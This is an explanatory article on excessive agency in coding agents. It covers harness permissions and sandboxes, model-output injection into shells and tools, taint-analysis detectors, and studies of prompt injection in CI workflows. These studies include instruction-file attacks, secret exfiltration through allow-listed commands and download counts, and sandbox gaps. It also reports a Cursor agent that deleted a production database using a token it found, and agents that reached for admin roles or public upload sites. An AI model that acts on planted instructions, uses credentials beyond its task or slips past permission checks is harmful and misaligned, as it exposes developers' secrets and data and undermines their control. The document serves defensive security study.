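# Model output injection and configuration inheritance as excessive-agency risks in coding agents

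## What is a coding agent, and when does it have too much agency?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the program searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs commands and repeats these steps until the tests pass. Well-known examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor from Anysphere. Earlier assistants suggested code for a person to paste in, whereas an agent's model output can change files on a disk or data on a server without a person carrying out the change.

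An agent's agency is its power to act, and it needs a good deal of that power to be useful. Security specialists call agency excessive when an agent has more functionality, permission or autonomy than its task needs, so that a bad output from the model can do damage. How much is too much depends on the software between the model and the computer.

### One turn of the loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies its context (the text it works from), checks permissions and carries out actions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code as a harness, with the Claude models running inside it.

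At the start of each turn, the harness sends the model a context containing standing instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the developer's request. The model returns plain text or one or more tool calls, which are structured requests such as "run this command" or "replace these lines in this file". The harness checks each call against the permission rules and runs it, refuses it or holds it for approval. It adds the result to the context, and the next turn starts. The loop ends when the model's output contains no tool call.

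Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a coding agent fixes the failing tests in `auth.ts` over four turns. In the first, the model requests the test command, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. In the second, the harness returns the contents of the source file and its test file. In the third, the model requests an edit and another test run, and the tests pass. In the fourth, the model reports success. A bigger job can take dozens of tool calls, and the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools unless someone caps the number of turns or the spending.

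Test output, file contents and web pages enter the same context as the developer's instructions. The harness labels them differently, but a model can still follow text in them as if the developer had typed it. This is called prompt injection.

When a rule blocks a tool call, the session continues. The model receives the rejection as the call's result, and it typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. So if a rule blocks one way of doing something destructive, the model may propose another on its next turn.

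### Rules, prompts and boundaries

Several parts of the harness decide what happens to a tool call. Others add to what the model can call or read.

| Term | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow rule | A setting that lets an action run without approval | `npm test` runs at once |
| Ask rule | A setting that makes the harness stop for confirmation | `git push` waits for a yes |
| Deny rule | A setting that blocks an action | The file tools cannot open `.env`, where many projects keep passwords |
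| Approval prompt | A question the harness puts to the developer before it acts | The screen shows `npm test` and offers "yes", "yes, and don't ask again" or "no" |
| Sandbox | Limits on files, processes and network that the operating system enforces | A build command can write to the project folder and nowhere else of importance |
| Hook | A command that the harness runs by itself at a set moment | Before each shell command, a script looks for web addresses in it and blocks the forbidden ones |
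| MCP server | A helper program that gives the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol | A browser server lets the agent open web pages |
| Instruction file | A text file of project conventions that the harness loads into the context | `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` names the test command and the house style |

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. In Anthropic's example, a developer denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows one harmless listing command. The listing command stays blocked because a narrower allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule. The harness combines rules from the organisation, the project and the individual developer.

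The harness enforces these rules regardless of the model's output. An instruction file only influences what the model outputs. A line in `CLAUDE.md` against pushing code makes a push less likely, but the harness will still run one if the model outputs the command and the rules permit it. People often confuse the rules with instruction files because both are in the same project folder and look like configuration.

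Permission rules for shell commands match the command's text, so the same program may escape a rule if it is started in a different way. Anthropic warns in the same documentation that a deny or ask rule on a shell command is not a security boundary around the program. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Permission rules partly address both. A sandbox addresses the first, and its limits hold even when the model misjudges what a command does. Codex has a separate setting for each question.

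Sandboxes leave gaps too. In Claude Code the sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic describes it as covering shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools run outside it under permission rules, while hooks and local MCP servers run outside it with the user's full access. The University of Vermont tells users that an agent can reach the same file through the file tools or the shell, and that a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. A sandbox also needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a hijacked agent could send away a developer's SSH keys, the files used to log in to other machines. Without file limits, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

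Until recently, the approval prompt was the main check on a coding agent, and it still is in Claude Code's Manual mode. In the newer auto mode, now the usual starting point for interactive sessions, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the developer's place, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason for the change that users were approving 97% of prompts anyway. Approvals can also carry over to later sessions. When a developer picks "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code normally saves an allow rule that applies anywhere in that repository.

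### The developer's own account

This matters because a coding agent normally runs on the developer's machine under the developer's user account, and so acts with the developer's authority. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." That includes the build tools and the test runner, which the task needs, but also whatever else the developer has logged in to, such as cloud accounts, package registries and production databases.

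In Manual mode, Claude Code's file tools ask for permission before they read or write outside the project folder. However, Anthropic notes that a shell command, once approved, can write anywhere the user's account can. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study that compares agents with operating systems, found no isolation of credentials in at least one of the agents it examined: every tool process, subagent (an agent that another agent starts) and MCP server inherited them, and any process under the same user account could read them.

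One example is the loss of a database in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS founder Jer Crane had given Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When the agent hit a credential mismatch, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that one call wiped out the production database and its backups. According to Notebookcheck, the token was created for managing web domains but permitted any operation.

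Crane is the main source for these events, and he had reason to blame his suppliers. The agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken, drew much press attention, but the model generated it afterwards, on request, so it is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. According to Crane's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, PocketOS had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, and Railway's interface required no confirmation before it destroyed the volume. The rules were only instructions to the model, and nothing on the machine or at the cloud provider enforced them.

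Nobody attacked PocketOS.

### What OWASP means by excessive agency

The standard definition of excessive agency comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community best known for its ranked lists of software weaknesses. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" of a large language model (LLM), "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause can be text planted by an attacker, a vague request, or a model making something up. The weakness exists before anything goes wrong, so a token with overly broad permissions counts even if no agent ever uses it.

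OWASP traces the problem to three root causes, and a given system may suffer from more than one.

Excessive functionality means the agent has tools its task doesn't require. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents in a repository might install a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them. Or a team might try out an MCP server, switch to a better one, and leave the first connected.

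An agent has excessive permissions when it uses the right tool through an account that can do too much. For example, an agent that only needs to read a database's structure might log in with an account that can also update and delete rows. The PocketOS token is another example.

A coding agent has excessive autonomy when it takes high-impact actions, such as deploying to live servers or overwriting a shared branch, without confirmation from a person or separate system. This is true even if each of its tools is sensible.

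OWASP's example shows that the three are distinct. A malicious message makes an assistant that summarises email forward the user's private mail to the sender. A tool that could only read mail would have prevented this, as would a login with read-only rights or a rule that the user must press "send".

Coding agents don't fit this scheme well. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, and its first example is a tool that runs shell commands. Coding agents depend heavily on that tool, because no one can list in advance every command a build or a bug hunt will need. Removing functionality can therefore help only so much, and most of the restraint has to come from limiting permissions and autonomy. How much agency is too much also depends on the agent's task. Permission to push code is ordinary for an agent that prepares releases but excessive for one that corrects spelling in the documentation.

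Anthropic's own staff have seen agents overreach by honest mistake. In the article announcing auto mode as the default, the company describes an agent that was asked for read-only access to billing data and tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control. In another session, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier stopped both actions. Anthropic selected these successes, so they are weak evidence of how often such a check fails, but they do show that a properly working agent can overreach on a legitimate request.

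### Power and checking

Excessive agency is easy to confuse with another entry in the same OWASP list, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which concerns "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of model output before it is passed to other components. Examples include software that feeds model output straight into a system shell, builds a database query from it without separating data from commands, or uses it unchecked as a file path. Anyone who can influence the model's input can then indirectly use the component that receives its output.

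Excessive agency concerns what a model's output can do, while improper output handling concerns whether the output was checked. A harness might write to the wrong place because it failed to check a file name from the model, but the damage is trivial if this happens in a sandbox that contains only a throwaway copy of the project. A harness can also parse a tool call correctly, match it to an allow rule and run it exactly as written, with a credential that can erase the company's data. Checking the form of the output would not reveal that risk.

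The line between excessive agency and inadequate checking is less clear in practice. OWASP's examples of excessive functionality include a tool meant to run one shell command that fails to block others, which is a failure of checking as much as of scope. Its remedies for excessive agency also include sanitizing model inputs and outputs.

In the edition OWASP (2026) published in August, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and is now LLM03. SC Media summarises the current wording as more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary, so the three root causes remain. Improper output handling dropped from fifth to tenth, as LLM10, after OWASP compared its community vote with a record of real incidents for the first time. Invicti, a security vendor, reports that this was the largest fall of any category, but that the category's scope grew to include terminals, which act on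 control codes hidden in the text they display. The ranking covers every kind of LLM application, from customer-service bots to search, so tenth place does not mean the risk is low for a program that runs in a terminal and whose model output routinely becomes shell commands.

Two routes in particular lead coding agents to do more than anyone intended. In model output injection, untrusted text passes through the model's output to a sink, a component such as a shell that acts on the text it receives. For example, a sentence that a stranger leaves in a bug report might reappear as part of a command the model writes. The literature mostly classifies this as improper output handling. In configuration inheritance, a session takes on settings from an organisation, a repository the developer has just downloaded or the agent that started the session, and the combined permissions can be broader than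 the project's owners intended. The harness is then more likely to allow a harmful request that arrives through injection.

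## How does text written by a model become an action?

Model output injection starts at a source, which is any place where a stranger can leave text that the model will read, such as a bug report, a web page or a downloaded library's documentation. The text passes through the model to a sink, which may be a shell, a database or a settings loader.

This pattern is older than language models. In a classic injection flaw, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query, and the database executes part of that input as a command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, catalogue versions of such flaws in which the input passes through a model first. They argue that the flaw usually lies in the component that trusts the model's output, not in the model. A developer who would never paste a visitor's text into a command may still paste a model's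 reply there, because the reply seems to come from the developer's own software.

Prompt injection is a common first step but not a necessary one. A model working properly can copy an odd file name from a bug report into its reply, and a character in that name may have a special meaning to the sink. The consequences are worse for coding agents than for chatbots. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) points out that earlier research on prompt injection mostly looked at harmful text or wrong calls by sandboxed agents, whereas coding editors have system privileges, so an attack can compromise the developer's machine.

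### A one-word label

Suppose an open-source project has a small script that sends the text of each new issue to a model and asks for a one-word label: `bug`, `feature`, `question` or `docs`. The script then pastes the reply into a command line for a made-up program called `set-label`.

```
reply = ask_model(issue_text)
run_in_shell("set-label 418 " + reply)
```

Usually the shell receives `set-label 418 bug`, and issue 418 gets its label. The prompt specifies a one-word reply, but the code doesn't enforce this. If the model replies `needs triage`, the shell splits the line at the spaces, and the program receives two words instead of one. If the reply contains a character that the shell treats as the end of a command, the shell runs whatever follows as a second command, with all the script's permissions. Anyone who can open an issue, which on a public project is nearly everyone, can try to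 cause such a reply.

A safer version takes two more lines.

```
reply = ask_model(issue_text).strip().lower()
if reply not in ["bug", "feature", "question", "docs"]:
    reply = "unsorted"
run_program(["set-label", "418", reply])
```

The fixed list limits the reply to one of four known words or a fallback. The last line starts `set-label` without a shell and passes it the reply as a single argument, so no character in the reply can start a new command.

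Either change would have stopped the second command, but each covers gaps in the other. Without the list, a stranger could still fill the tracker with nonsense labels, and `set-label` might treat a reply that starts with a dash as one of its own options. Without the single argument, the script is safe only while every label is a plain word. If a colleague later added `won't fix`, the shell would treat the apostrophe as the start of a quoted string.

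A stranger can still get the wrong label applied, for example by writing an issue that leads the model to label a serious bug as a question. The damage is limited to that one mislabeled issue, whatever the wording.

Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, makes a similar comparison with three agent tools that contain the same command-running operation. In one, the agent's input reaches the command. In another, a constant overwrites the input first, and in the third, the code checks the input against a list of allowed values. A search for dangerous operations would return all three. Cui's analyser found 23,866 security-sensitive operations in 67 agent repositories, with evidence that outside input might reach them in 41% of cases and signs of a possible guard in 13%. Of the 22 behaviours Cui reproduced by experiment, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20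 had guards and did not qualify as vulnerabilities. That sample is too small to give a rate for all agents, but it shows that finding a dangerous operation is not enough to establish a vulnerability.

### Other routes to a sink

The label script inserts model output into a shell string. A commit message, branch name or file path can cause the same problem when a script builds a command around it. Model output also reaches sinks in four other ways.

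Model output most commonly becomes an action in a coding agent through a direct tool call. The harness receives the tool's name and arguments as structured data, so there is no command line for an argument to break out of. But the tool may still use an argument unsafely after the harness accepts it. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers for *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*. In 81% of the vulnerabilities, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation inside the server.

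One of these servers converts web pages to plain text. It checked only that the web address wasn't empty, so an attacker could get the model to request pages from the server's private network. A contributor then restricted the tool to public web addresses, but a user pointed out that the new filter could still be bypassed. Shi and colleagues found that the protocol leaves security to the model's judgement, and that only 7% of the 1,856 tools they examined had any security guidance in their descriptions. When they added such guidance and made the model reconsider each call, only 0.13% of their attacks succeeded, but this safeguard still depends on the model following instructions.

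Model output can also go to another program that parses it, such as a database, a template engine or a browser. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an agent application that passed the model's reply to a template engine as the template itself, instead of inserting it into a template as text. Anyone who could steer the reply could run code on the server. The 2026 OWASP list also covers programs that automatically fetch images or links mentioned in model output, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Fetching such an image can leak private data through its web address.

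Developers often ask for structured output, such as JSON, to make parsing more reliable. A parser can then confirm that the reply has a `label` field containing text, but hostile text would also pass this check. To protect the label script, the schema, which formally describes the expected fields, has to restrict `label` to the four permitted values. A field that must hold free text, such as a summary, can't be restricted this way, so the program that receives it has to treat it as untrusted.

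Text that an agent writes to a file can run later, when a test runner loads the test file, a build tool loads the build script, or a shell loads its start-up file. If the file contains the agent's own settings, the write can change what the harness allows next. The delay also makes the cause of an action hard to find. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast to its memory and, days later, copies the figures into a report. The second session's log shows an ordinary memory lookup and no sign of the original document.

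The last route is a report from one agent to another. A subagent might summarize a web page and repeat a sentence planted there as a recommendation, which the parent agent then receives from its own subagent. This matters most when the parent can do things that the subagent can't. OWASP describes an extension with administrative functions meant for a more privileged model. The extension shuts down after it receives an unchecked reply from a general-purpose model. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), which searches agent code for such paths, includes calls to other models in its list of possible sinks.

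### When a well-formed command is the wrong one

Escaping is the classic remedy for injection. The programmer marks where the data begins and ends, usually with quotation marks or by passing it separately, so that the interpreter can't run it as a command. OWASP recommends this for model output too, advising developers to treat the model like any other user and to keep model-written values separate from the text of a database query. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre goes further and advises against ever piping model output into a shell.

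This is good advice for the label script, where the developer wrote the command and the model supplies one word. But a coding agent's shell tool exists to run commands that the model writes, so the harness has no fixed part to protect and no data to quote. If the harness quoted the whole string, the shell would treat it as the name of a program and find none. Without the quotes, the shell runs a correctly formed command, whatever the command does.

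In OWASP's database version of this problem, a user asks a chat assistant for a query that deletes every table, and the model writes a valid one. Keeping values separate from the SQL code doesn't help, because the query is meant to delete the tables.

eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration against coding agents. A developer asked an agent for help with a repository, the agent ran into an error, and it ran an initialisation step from the project's documentation. That step gave the attacker access under the developer's user account. The agent did not need to recognise anything as malicious, since following set-up instructions is part of its normal work.

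Well-formed calls can also go wrong when nobody is attacking. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes to a file path it should have read from. In another example, the agent loads passwords while debugging and later includes them in an email. A format check would pass both calls. To catch the email, the harness would need a record of where its contents came from and whether they may go to that recipient. The paper therefore proposes that agents mark sensitive data when they read it, keep the marks across sessions, and block any tool call that would send marked data somewhere unauthorised.

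OWASP now splits its guidance in a similar way. Invicti explains that OWASP's LLM list covers models used as components inside an application, while a separate list for agentic applications covers models that act using their own tools and memory. The label script belongs to the first group and a coding agent with a shell to the second. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit what its outputs can reach.

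### Following text through a model

Security tools look for injection flaws with taint analysis, which marks data from untrusted sources as tainted and follows it through the program. If the program copies a tainted variable into another, the second becomes tainted too. A sanitiser, such as a check against a fixed list, removes the mark. If tainted data reaches a sink, the tools report a possible vulnerability. Static tools do this by reading the code, and dynamic tools by observing a run.

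This works because the tool can read each function and work out which inputs affect its output. A model call has no such code, and the model may copy the issue text word for word, paraphrase it, shorten it to a sentence, reduce it to a label or ignore it. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, never mark a model's reply as a source, so they would lose track of the issue text at the line where the label script calls the model.

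The cautious alternative is to treat everything as tainted once the model has read anything untrusted. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) adopts this rule on the grounds that, in general, nobody can determine whether a given text influenced a model. The taint covers files the model writes and later rereads, and only a check outside the model can remove it. The rule should miss nothing, but it produces many false alarms. For example, after a coding agent opens one stranger's bug report, the rest of its work in that session counts as untrusted.

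Earlier detectors focused on finding paths an attacker could use. LLMSmith combined static analysis with test prompts and reported 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. AgentFuzz automatically searched for prompts that trigger such flaws. More recent work tries to model what happens inside the call.

#### PRISM

Xu and colleagues built PRISM to estimate which inputs to a model call affect its output. They reconstructed model calls from public Python projects, ran them, and collected 8,119 input-output pairs. They defined 25 labels for how an input can show up in an output, such as "fragment copy", "paraphrase", "category label" and "ignored". Three models from different companies label each input, and PRISM keeps a label if at least two of them agree.

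Four labels mean that the content didn't get through: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability, or refused. PRISM treats an input as blocked only if all its labels are among these four. Otherwise the input is reachable, and the rule for taint is

tainted(output) ⇔ at least one input is both tainted and reachable.

A model then reads the surrounding code to judge whether the output reaches a particular sink.

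The test covered 62 Python files with at least one dangerous sink, and 22 of the files were vulnerable. Three human reviewers examined 353 pairs of inputs and sinks, and judged that in 110 of them an attacker who controlled the input could influence what reached the sink. In the results below, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, recall is the share of real flows found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

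| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every model output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Ask a model directly (best of four) | 58.1% | 68.2% | 62.8% |
| PRISM (best of four) | 72.5% | 93.6% | 81.7% |

PRISM's labels contribute less than the table might suggest, because they rarely rule out a flow. Only 7% of the 8,119 pairs were fully blocked. Much of the gain over asking a model directly probably comes from splitting one hard question into two easier ones, which is also how Xu and colleagues explain it.

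When the model used an input to write shell commands, attacker-influenced content could reach the sink in 7 of 8 cases (87.5%), compared with 4 of 26 (15.4%) when it reduced the input to a category label. The samples are small, but the results fit the label example. A model that returns only a category gives an attacker little control over the output, and the fixed list ensures that the model returns a category.

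PRISM mostly misses indirect flows, where the model's output passes through a framework, a chain of callbacks or several processing steps before it reaches the sink. It can also label an input as ignored when that input subtly shaped the reply. Xu and colleagues tested only single model calls and left chains, where one call's output feeds the next, for later work. That is a significant gap for coding agents, which may make dozens of calls in a session.

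They also tried PRISM on six vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and it correctly classified the code before and after each fix. They had tried to reproduce all the project's closed prompt-injection reports, but only these six still worked on the two models they used, because safety training had stopped the others. The same code flaw can therefore be exploitable with one model but not another. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise found large differences between seven models connected to the same deliberately vulnerable application.

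#### Agent Audit

*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a simpler approach, a scanner that reads Python code and MCP configuration files without running a model. It treats the model's reply as a taint source and looks for a path from there to a sink such as a shell or a database. It would flag the first label script as suspicious because the reply goes straight into a command.

On a benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Two general scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 with no false alarms. The comparison favours Agent Audit because its developers built the benchmark and more than half of the vulnerabilities were exposed credentials or faulty MCP configurations. Semgrep has no rules for faulty MCP configurations.

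The scanner follows taint only within a single function, so it misses the connection when one function asks the model for a label and another runs the command. Well-organised programs often divide the work this way. For JavaScript and TypeScript, which many agent tools are written in, the scanner does only a basic text search.

The scanner also cuts its confidence in a finding to a fifth when code quotes a value, binds it as a query parameter or checks its type. That makes sense for quoting in the label script, but it is generous for a type check, which only confirms that the reply is text. At a fifth of the usual starting confidence, the scanner hides the finding.

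#### NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to examine the log of an agent's finished run. It looks for content that passed from a source to a sink and for decisions that a source influenced, including across sessions or agents. Influence matters as well as content because, in the label script, an issue's text can lead the model to choose the word `question` even if that word doesn't appear in the issue.

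To find copied content, NeuroTaint adds a unique code to text from a source and checks whether the code turns up in a later tool call. It also looks for shared wording and similar meaning. If it finds no match, it replaces the source text with something neutral and has a model predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision. The model that makes the prediction also assigns its confidence score.

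NeuroTaint's test used 400 scenarios, half of them containing a real flow, in 20 agent frameworks. NeuroTaint reached an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system that tracks which tools handled untrusted data. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the flows that NeuroTaint targets. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that measures only whether an agent acted unsafely, the two systems scored almost the same.

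NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the misses, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had left too little resemblance between source and sink. In the other three, the source changed the agent's decision but left almost no trace in the call. Most of the false alarms came from outputs that were on the same topic as an untrusted source, or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

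These results come from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model. With Claude Opus 4.6, recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547, partly because the stronger model often didn't carry out the planted instruction, so there was less to detect. NeuroTaint can help an investigator trace a harmful command to the web page behind it, but only after the command has run.

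## What can go wrong when an agent's output feeds an automated build?

Many projects run coding agents unattended on continuous integration (CI) servers, which build and test a project automatically every time someone changes it. On GitHub, people propose changes by opening pull requests and report bugs by opening issues. Either event can start a workflow, a script stored in the repository that tells GitHub what to run on a temporary machine called a runner.

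Workflows often post comments, apply labels and publish new versions as well as run tests, and they need credentials for this. A runner may hold a GitHub token for the repository, cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services (Microsoft, 2026). A stranger who opens an issue on a public project can therefore start a program on a machine that holds some of these credentials. GitHub is stricter about pull requests. If someone proposes a change from their own copy of the project (a fork), the usual trigger withholds the repository's secrets, though maintainers can choose another trigger that supplies them.

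When a workflow runs an agent instead of an ordinary script, a stranger's text can affect what the workflow does as well as when it runs. The run is also headless, meaning no person is present to answer questions, so the maintainers have to approve the agent's tools in advance. Later steps then use whatever the agent leaves behind, such as a label or a changed file. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examines 1,033 AI-assisted actions (reusable workflow components), distinguishes two patterns. In "Prompt-to-Agent", outside text reaches the agent's prompt and the agent does the damage with its own tools. In "Prompt-to-Script", the text influences an output, such as the label, that a later script uses.

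### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, the security company Aikido published an early demonstration, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*. It described a workflow that sorted new issues in Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI. Any GitHub user could file an issue. The developers had stored the issue text in environment variables, a standard precaution that keeps it out of the shell command, but the workflow also put the text into the model's prompt.

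The agent had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. It was permitted to run only commands that print text or view, edit or comment on an issue. Daelman tested the workflow in a private copy with test credentials by filing an issue containing hidden instructions, and the agent edited the issue to include the secrets. On a public project, anyone could have read them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

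By default, the equivalent actions for Claude Code and Codex start only when someone with write access to the project triggers them, but each has a setting that lets anyone do so. In Daelman's tests of Claude Code's action, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token once maintainers had changed that setting. This was true even if the workflow left the issue text out of the prompt, because the agent fetched the text itself. Codex was vulnerable only if maintainers had also weakened a second safeguard. GitHub's AI Inference, a simpler tool for calling a model, became risky when maintainers connected it to GitHub's MCP server.

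Aikido, which sells a scanner for this problem, reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected but didn't name them. Daelman acknowledged that only some of the workflows had confirmed attack routes.

### GitInject

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on live workflows. For each run, their software creates a real GitHub repository, installs a workflow, submits the hostile text and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then checks the result and deletes the repository. They tested five workflows: two that use Claude Code to review pull requests and sort issues, a Codex reviewer, and assistants built on Gemini CLI and the coding agent Cline.

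The study tested eleven named attacks in 23 combinations of attack and workflow. Fifteen of the combinations succeeded with at least one model, and each vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the study rated high severity.

| Aim of the attack | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Make the agent publish a credential | 5 of 10 |
| Make a reviewer overlook a planted flaw | 5 of 6 |
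| Make the agent list the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
| Run up the owner's model bill | 4 of 4 |

The location of the hostile text mattered much more than its wording. Leaving aside the billing attack, six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every instruction placed in the description of a pull request or issue. But seven of the nine followed the attackers' instructions when they were in an instruction file in the pull request, such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The runner fetches the proposed version of the project, and the harness loads the file as though the maintainers had written it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten rewordings of each of two attacks all worked from the instruction file and all failed from the description.

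In one test, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with an instruction file that narrowed what the reviewer should look for. Claude's review didn't mention the flaw, but Claude reported it when the researchers left out the instruction file. This attack needs no shell command or stolen password because it only has to keep a comment out of the review.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of instruction-file attack, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the newest Gemini model in the test, followed both. A billing attack still worked on Opus 4.7 because it only requires the agent to keep working on a very long pull request. The attack cost the owner $1.11 per pull request when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused.

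Isbarov and colleagues also tried two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows they wrote themselves. The instruction file succeeded in all five runs of each attack on both platforms. The same text in a pull request's description failed on GitLab, as it had on GitHub, but extracted a token in all five runs on Hugging Face. They suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate a contributor's text from the operator's instructions, but didn't confirm this.

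#### Which settings helped

The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request and counted how many of five legitimate review tasks still worked.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Legitimate tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Don't save the GitHub token in the project folder | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
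| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| The three defences above together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four defences above together | 0 | 3 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The first defence is to set `persist-credentials: false` in GitHub's standard step for fetching a project, which otherwise saves the token in a file. This doesn't protect keys stored elsewhere, and an agent with a shell still found the Gemini key in another process.

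The trusted-author filter stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders, so the result is little evidence that it would stop a hostile instruction file that a maintainer has already merged. The filter also denies agent reviews to outside contributors, whose pull requests maintainers may most want help reviewing. When the agent can only advise, every attack still achieves its original goal. The agent can no longer merge a bad change by itself, but it can still leak a key or recommend the change to a person who trusts the review.

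Removing Markdown files is a stopgap because it would not cover other routes. Gemini CLI can also load custom commands from another file format, and Claude Code's action accepts custom tools written as code. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test those routes.

#### How far the results reach

Live tests and simulations gave different results. Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 comparable cases in three established simulators. Of the 14 that had succeeded on GitHub, AgentDojo missed ten, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14, since none of the simulators reproduces details such as the token saved on disk. Live testing also ruled out an attack. Hostile text in a build log led Claude to move a release label to unreviewed code in all five runs from the owner's account, but when the researchers tried it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the workflow.

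Each combination of attack, workflow and model had only five runs, so even zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%. The researchers changed the Gemini workflow's trigger to one that supplies secrets to outside pull requests, an option Google documents with a warning, but left the other GitHub workflows as the vendors had published them. They reported the flaws to the vendors before publication, so some of these attacks may no longer work.

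Many workflows may be exposed. In September 2026 their search of GitHub returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Claude Code's action, 2,200 for Codex and 1,600 for Gemini CLI. The search doesn't show how many of them let strangers start the agent.

### The Novee findings

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, attacked the vendors' own repositories and presented the results at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In an interview for Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he called prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism". In his view, the vulnerabilities were in the harness, where one component marked something as safe and another relied on that result in a different setting.

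Anthropic fixed its workflow three times. It had approved some Git commands in advance and ran 23 checks on them for injection, but the checks missed an ordinary option that makes Git start another program. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on the talk, an outsider could open an issue that used this option to run code and take every secret in the workflow. After Anthropic removed general shell access, Meged found that some commands on the harness's read-only list could read files outside the project, and that the workflow published their output in its run summary. Anthropic at first considered the file reading outside its threat model, but it closed the output channel.

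In the third round, Meged used the agent's web tool, which could contact about 98 approved sites without asking. One of these sites shows public download counts, which the agent's requests could change in a pattern that encoded a secret. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of this flaw, lists Claude Code 2.1.163 as the fixed version and no known exploitation as of 23 June. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, users with automatic updates already have the fix.

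Microsoft found a related gap in Claude Code. The sandbox removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still access the workflow's Anthropic key. Anthropic blocked this in version 2.1.128 on 5 May 2026.

Google's workflow removed the keys from the environment it gave shell commands, but they remained in the parent process, where a command could look for them. The list of permitted commands should have prevented this. According to Google's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI ignored the details of that list in its automatic-approval mode, so allowing one harmless shell command allowed all of them. Headless runs also trusted the project folder's settings automatically. The advisory has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Version 0.39.1 enforces the list in that mode and requires explicit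 trust for the folder, a change that Google warned could break existing workflows.

A maintainer who followed Daelman's advice to restrict the agent's tools could still have been exposed until April 2026, because the harness didn't apply the restriction.

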